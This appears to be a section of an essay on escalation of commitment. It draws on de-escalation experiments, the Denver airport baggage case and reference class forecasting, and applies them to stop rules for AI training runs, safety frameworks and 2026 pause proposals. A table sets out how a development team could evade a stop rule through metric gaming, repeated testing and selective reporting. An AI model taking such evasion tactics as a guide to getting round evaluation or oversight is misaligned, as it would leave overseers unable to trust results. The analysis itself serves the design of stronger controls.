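If people keep funding failing projects to show that they were right, as Staw argued, stopping should be easier when being wrong costs them less. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six techniques for people who had made an investment, received bad news and then had to decide how much more to invest. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, summarise the techniques and their results:

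| What the researchers did | Effect on further investment |
|---|---|
| Asked people to list the pros and cons of each option | No clear reduction |
| Asked people to set minimum targets, with a change of policy if they missed them | Reduced it |
| Made a bad outcome less threatening | Reduced it |
| Told people that their decisions revealed their ability | No clear reduction |
| Told people that others would judge how they made the decision | Reduced it |
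| Told people that others would judge how the first investment turned out | Increased it |

The finding on accountability may not be reliable. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to replicate the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), which failed. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They again found none in a second experiment with more participants and stronger instructions about accountability. They did not test the other techniques, so the results on minimum targets and reduced threat still rest on the original study.

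Another reason to judge managers on how they decide is that sound decisions to continue often end in failure. If the company punishes every failure, managers will avoid good risks and hide bad news about projects already in trouble.

Pala and colleagues tried a different remedy on students who played a supermarket director. Each student had supported a discount strategy, learned that it was doing badly, and could then invest up to €1 million more in it. Students who received no help invested an average of €624,000, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of factors affecting the business and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors influenced each other. The diagram reduced investment by about half a standard deviation compared with no help, but the difference between the diagram and the list was not statistically significant. The exercise had no correct answer, so investing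 less was not necessarily wiser.

### Stop rules for failing products

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five remedies on senior executives, who had to decide whether to keep a failing new product. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of them kept it, depending on the condition. All 20 academic experts who saw the financial figures for the same decision chose to drop it.

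The two remedies that worked best were bringing in a new decision-maker and using a stop rule that somebody else had written before the launch. Giving the executives better information did little, because they interpreted it in the product's favour. Asking them to write their own stop rule also did little, and some of them ignored the rule when its conditions were met.

This conflicts with Simonson and Staw's result on minimum targets, where people also set their own targets. A useful target may be harder to set when success depends on market share, growth and competitors. If so, the executives' results are the better guide for a frontier model, because its developer faces the same kind of uncertainty.

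In the 2006 experiment, a company had spent $2.5 million launching an improved valve for trucks. Two years later, the valve's market share was well below the forecast because of a production fault that nobody could correct. The company could sell the equipment for more than it could expect to earn by continuing. Stopping was therefore clearly right, which makes this a better test than Staw's original task. Even so, 68 of the 130 business students and managers in the analysis (52%) chose to continue.

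In a study by Biyalogorsky and colleagues, some participants had made the launch decision themselves and had been told that a success would speed up their careers. Others had only given their boss an anonymous forecast, then spent the next two years on another project. The researchers concluded that people kept going because of their early optimism about the product, whether or not they had chosen to launch it.

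The evidence that optimism affects the decision to continue is strong, but the study does not rule out an effect of responsibility. People who had made the launch decision had 2.3 times the odds of continuing. After the researchers adjusted for how promising each person thought the product was, the ratio was still 2.2 but no longer statistically significant (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 6).

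If optimism matters this much, a new decision-maker should be someone who has not spent a year listening to the team's presentations. Another executive from the same leadership group may share all of the team's beliefs about the project, even without being responsible for it.

### New decision-makers in banks and companies

When a bank admits that a borrower probably won't repay, it has to record a loss, which reflects badly on whoever approved the loan. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, studied banks' records and found that banks whose top managers had changed were more willing to recognise and write off bad loans.

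However, banks do not replace managers at random. A board may dismiss an executive because the loans have gone bad. A new executive also has a selfish reason to record large losses immediately, and may write off too much, because the predecessor gets the blame and later results look better.

Other studies of real organisations also found limited benefits. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), who found that changing the decision-maker in commercial lending reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested two of Staw and Ross's prescriptions in a working organisation. Separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for the next helped only under some conditions. Making failure less risky for the project did not help, although reducing the threat of a bad outcome had worked in Simonson and Staw's experiment.

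### Forecasting from similar projects

A stop date is useful only if the schedule behind it was realistic. To counter the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting with the record of similar projects instead of the details of the current one. Flyvbjerg developed this into reference class forecasting, in which planners collect comparable projects, measure how far each overran, and use the spread of overruns to adjust their own estimate.

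Suppose a developer's last ten models took the following multiples of their planned time: 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0. The team expects the next model to take 20 weeks. Half of the earlier models were finished within 1.35 times their planned time, which suggests 27 weeks for this one. If the company wants an 80% chance of meeting its announced date, it should allow 36 weeks.

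The same record also helps once a project is late. If the model is still unfinished just after week 32, it has taken longer than seven of the ten earlier projects. The other three took 36, 44 and 60 weeks on the same scale, so the median estimate for finishing is now week 44. An executive who is then told "four more weeks" has good reason to doubt it.

Some evidence suggests that this works on individuals. In one of Buehler and colleagues' experiments, students who only recalled earlier tasks remained too optimistic, but those who had to connect those memories to the present task made more realistic predictions. AI companies would have difficulty choosing past projects for comparison, because few frontier projects exist, each new model may use different methods, and a team can always argue that the slow projects were special cases. Someone outside the team should choose the projects and include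 cancelled models, because leaving them out would make past projects look faster than they were.

### Protected channels for bad news

A forecast or a stop rule is useless if the decision-maker never sees the bad result. In the earlier example of the mum effect, four people had to pass on a warning, and it had a 41% chance of reaching the top. A channel that needs only one person to pass it on would raise that chance to 80%.

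Such a channel also has to protect the people who use it. American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those who report promptly. An equivalent in an AI company might be a right to send test results straight to the board. Anthropic's proposed federal AI law includes whistleblower protections, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

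There is little direct evidence that channels for raising warnings work. Executives tend to ignore messengers without an official role, so the person who receives warnings needs formal authority to take them to the board.

### How Denver stopped waiting for its baggage system

A company often has choices other than finishing a project or abandoning it. *Cutting Your Losses*, by Mark Keil and Ramiro Montealegre in MIT Sloan Management Review, counts a major change of direction as de-escalation too. The paper, whose cases include Denver's new airport, divides withdrawal into four stages: recognising the problem, re-examining the project's course, looking for alternatives and carrying out an exit.

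Denver planned to open its new airport in October 1993 with an automated system that would carry luggage to every concourse in small carts on tracks. BAE Automated Systems was building it for about $193 million. The system was not working by then, and the city postponed the opening repeatedly. In the spring of 1994, reporters watched a demonstration in which the system damaged bags and scattered their contents. Mayor Wellington Webb then postponed the opening without naming a new date, which made the problem impossible to deny.

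The city hired Logplan, a German consulting firm, to re-examine the project. In August 1994, after looking at alternatives, Webb announced that Denver would build a conventional system of conveyor belts, tugs and carts for about $50 million. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late. A reduced version of the automated system served one concourse until United Airlines switched it off in 2005.

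The delay was costing about $1 million a day, so the conventional system would pay for itself if it brought the opening forward by 50 days. That calculation did not depend on the $193 million. The conventional system also made it easier for the city to change course, because nobody had to declare the automated one worthless first. An AI company can make changing course easier in the same way if it keeps an older model in service, or has a licence for another company's model ready, before it decides what to do with its own late model.

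One case cannot show that following the four stages leads to a better result. Denver also took nearly a year after the first missed date to choose an alternative that already existed in other airports.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations stop building or using AI systems. They found 91 such cases in a public database of AI incidents, and in 77 of them the system was already in use. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that had continued although the respondent thought they should have been stopped.

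The reasons for stopping differ widely between the two sources. Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91 public cases but were relevant to only three of the 17 in the survey. Practitioners mentioned technical difficulties in 14 cases, resource shortages in nine and organisational problems in nine. The database collects incidents and controversies, so it contains more ethical disputes. The survey is better evidence about quiet cancellations, but with 28 volunteers it is too small to show how common each reason is.

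In the case closest to frontier development, an organisation tried to build its own language model to compete with industry but gave up at the evaluation stage. It didn't have enough computing power or data to justify the system, and buying one was cheaper or easier. In terms of the forward-looking test, C was high and A was attractive.

Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to stop. Two teams had trouble getting reliable correct answers to train or check their systems, but gave up only after they had begun building models. In one of the five cases that continued, the respondent had warned a client about false output, but the client wanted an AI product anyway.

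Chappidi and Singh excluded some public cases because the system had come back, sometimes after a small change. Several practitioners also expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, for example when they had "more time". Chappidi and Singh therefore recommend that organisations write down their conditions for restarting.

### A stop rule for a training run

Suppose a developer plans a training run that will cost $400 million, including later work on the model. Halfway through, finishing would cost another $200 million. Success would be worth $1 billion, and the best other use of the chips and staff is worth a net $100 million. The developer should continue only if the chance of success, p, is above 0.3, because p × $1 billion − $200 million must be more than $100 million.

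Nobody can observe p directly, so the rule needs a substitute. Say that in earlier runs, models that solved 40% of a private set of programming tasks at the halfway point had about a 0.3 chance of becoming good enough to release. The company could then adopt this rule before training starts:

> On 1 March 2027, or once the run has cost $200 million, whichever comes first, the evaluation group will test the latest saved version on 500 private programming tasks. If it solves fewer than 200, Maria Lind, the chief financial officer, will stop the run that day. The run may restart only after the research team has found the cause, shown in a smaller run that the fix works, and obtained a new budget from the board.

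Each part leaves a way out for a determined team:

| Part of the rule | How the team could evade it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Train on similar tasks, or test many versions and report the best | Keep the tasks from the team and allow one test of one version |
| Date | Report a technical fault and postpone the test | Count a missing result as a failure |
| Spending limit | Charge some of the chips or staff to another project | Also limit the chip-hours used, whoever pays for them |
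| Decision-maker | Show Lind only the favourable evidence, or ask the chief executive to overrule her | Send the result to Lind and the board together, and require written reasons for overruling her |
| Restart conditions | Rename the model, or present a small change as a repair | Apply the conditions to any run that reuses the stopped model |

Repeated testing is a particularly easy way to evade the rule. A version that solves 38% of such tasks on average has about a 19% chance of solving 200 or more out of 500 by luck. If the team tests ten such versions, each on a fresh set of tasks, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%.

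The rule can also stop a good run. A version that solves 42% of tasks on average would still fail a single test about 17% of the time. The company could allow a second test for scores close to the limit, but it would have to define "close" in advance. Otherwise, people could stretch the definition to include any disappointing score.

The pass mark depends on how much work remains, so a company that wants several checkpoints should work out a separate pass mark for each. Three-quarters of the way through, for example, with $100 million left to spend and the same alternative, a 0.2 chance of success would be enough to continue.

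### Safety frameworks as stop rules

A safety framework is a stop rule whose metric is a dangerous capability and whose restart condition is a set of safeguards. It usually has no fixed date because it takes effect when a model reaches a threshold. In most cases the company writes the rule, runs the tests and interprets the results. The experiments on product launches suggest that such self-written rules are weak.

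The companies' changes to their own frameworks in 2025 and 2026 also suggest that a rule holds better if it is hard to change when it becomes inconvenient. For example, a company could commit to publishing any amendment that relaxes a rule 90 days before it takes effect, and to exempting models already in training from the amendment. It could still tighten the rule at once, but it could not relax it for a model that had just failed.

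Unclear tests also leave room for argument. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time would still pass 300 trials in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so passing all 300 doesn't rule out that rate of misbehavior. A framework needs to specify how many trials are enough and who has to prove what. Otherwise the burden of proof may shift to the testers, as it did to Thiokol's engineers.

A company can also follow its own rule more often when it loses less by doing so. It helps to have a fallback product, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and contracts that let the company move chips to other work.

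### The 2026 proposals

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic put forward new rules for slowing or pausing development. OpenAI proposes that developers continue frontier training only after making a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed capability thresholds that developers would share. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and it wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Both companies have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them.

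| Proposal | Who could overrule it | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case before training continues | The company's leaders, unless an outsider has to approve it | Outsiders who can see the underlying evidence |
| Shared capability thresholds | Any developer that leaves the agreement, unless a law binds it | Whoever runs the common tests |
| Anthropic's own 14-day wait | Anthropic | People with access to records of how staff use the model |
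| A wait of 60 to 90 days in law | Legislators, or a regulator with power to make exceptions | A regulator with access to the same records |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, unless a law guarantees their access | The evaluators, within the limits of what they can see |

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that continuing is safe. But if the same executives commission and accept the case, they can approve a weak one. Zvi makes a similar objection to the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He finds the existing reports useful and sometimes embarrassing for the companies, but doesn't see how to specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. As an example, he says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, alongside the one it actually uses.

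Shared thresholds address the fear that a rival will carry on, which Anthropic gave as its reason for weakening its commitment to pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes an earlier scheme of this kind. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work. The other developers are told and pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after adequate safeguards are in place. The scheme works only if developers agree on the tests and trust each other's results, since a company that hides a failure gains time while its rivals wait.

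A shared threshold also has to cover the right companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. It suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, which would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Zvi replies that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that there are ways to manage the risk.

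Anthropic's waiting period is the simplest of the proposals to check, because a date is easier to verify than an argument about safety. It gives testers time, and its length matters. If a dangerous ability takes an average of 60 days to find, as in the previous section's example, testers have a 21% chance of finding it within 14 days, 63% within 60 and 78% within 90. But a waiting period alone doesn't require any test result, so the model could start helping to build its successor on day 15 even if the tests had gone badly or were unfinished. A company could also start the clock with an early version and then keep changing the model.

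Embedded evaluators could watch for such evasions and help verify every other proposal. Zvi calls the commitment excellent but says the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Access alone also does not let an evaluator stop anything. Zvi has the same worry about independent tests and audits. The main developers already accept these, but a bad result may have no consequences.

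Under Anthropic's legislative proposal, The Decoder reports, a federal agency could block risky models, and companies would face civil penalties for false statements. Each developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient. That system is needed because the evaluator's fee is itself a financial tie if the developer can hire a different evaluator.

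A regulator with this power would be the closest equivalent to the stop rule written by outsiders that worked best in the product experiments. It could also make mistakes. In the essay that accompanied the proposal, Amodei acknowledged that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions. He wants developers to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. Zvi agrees, but thinks liability alone would not give companies enough reason to be careful.
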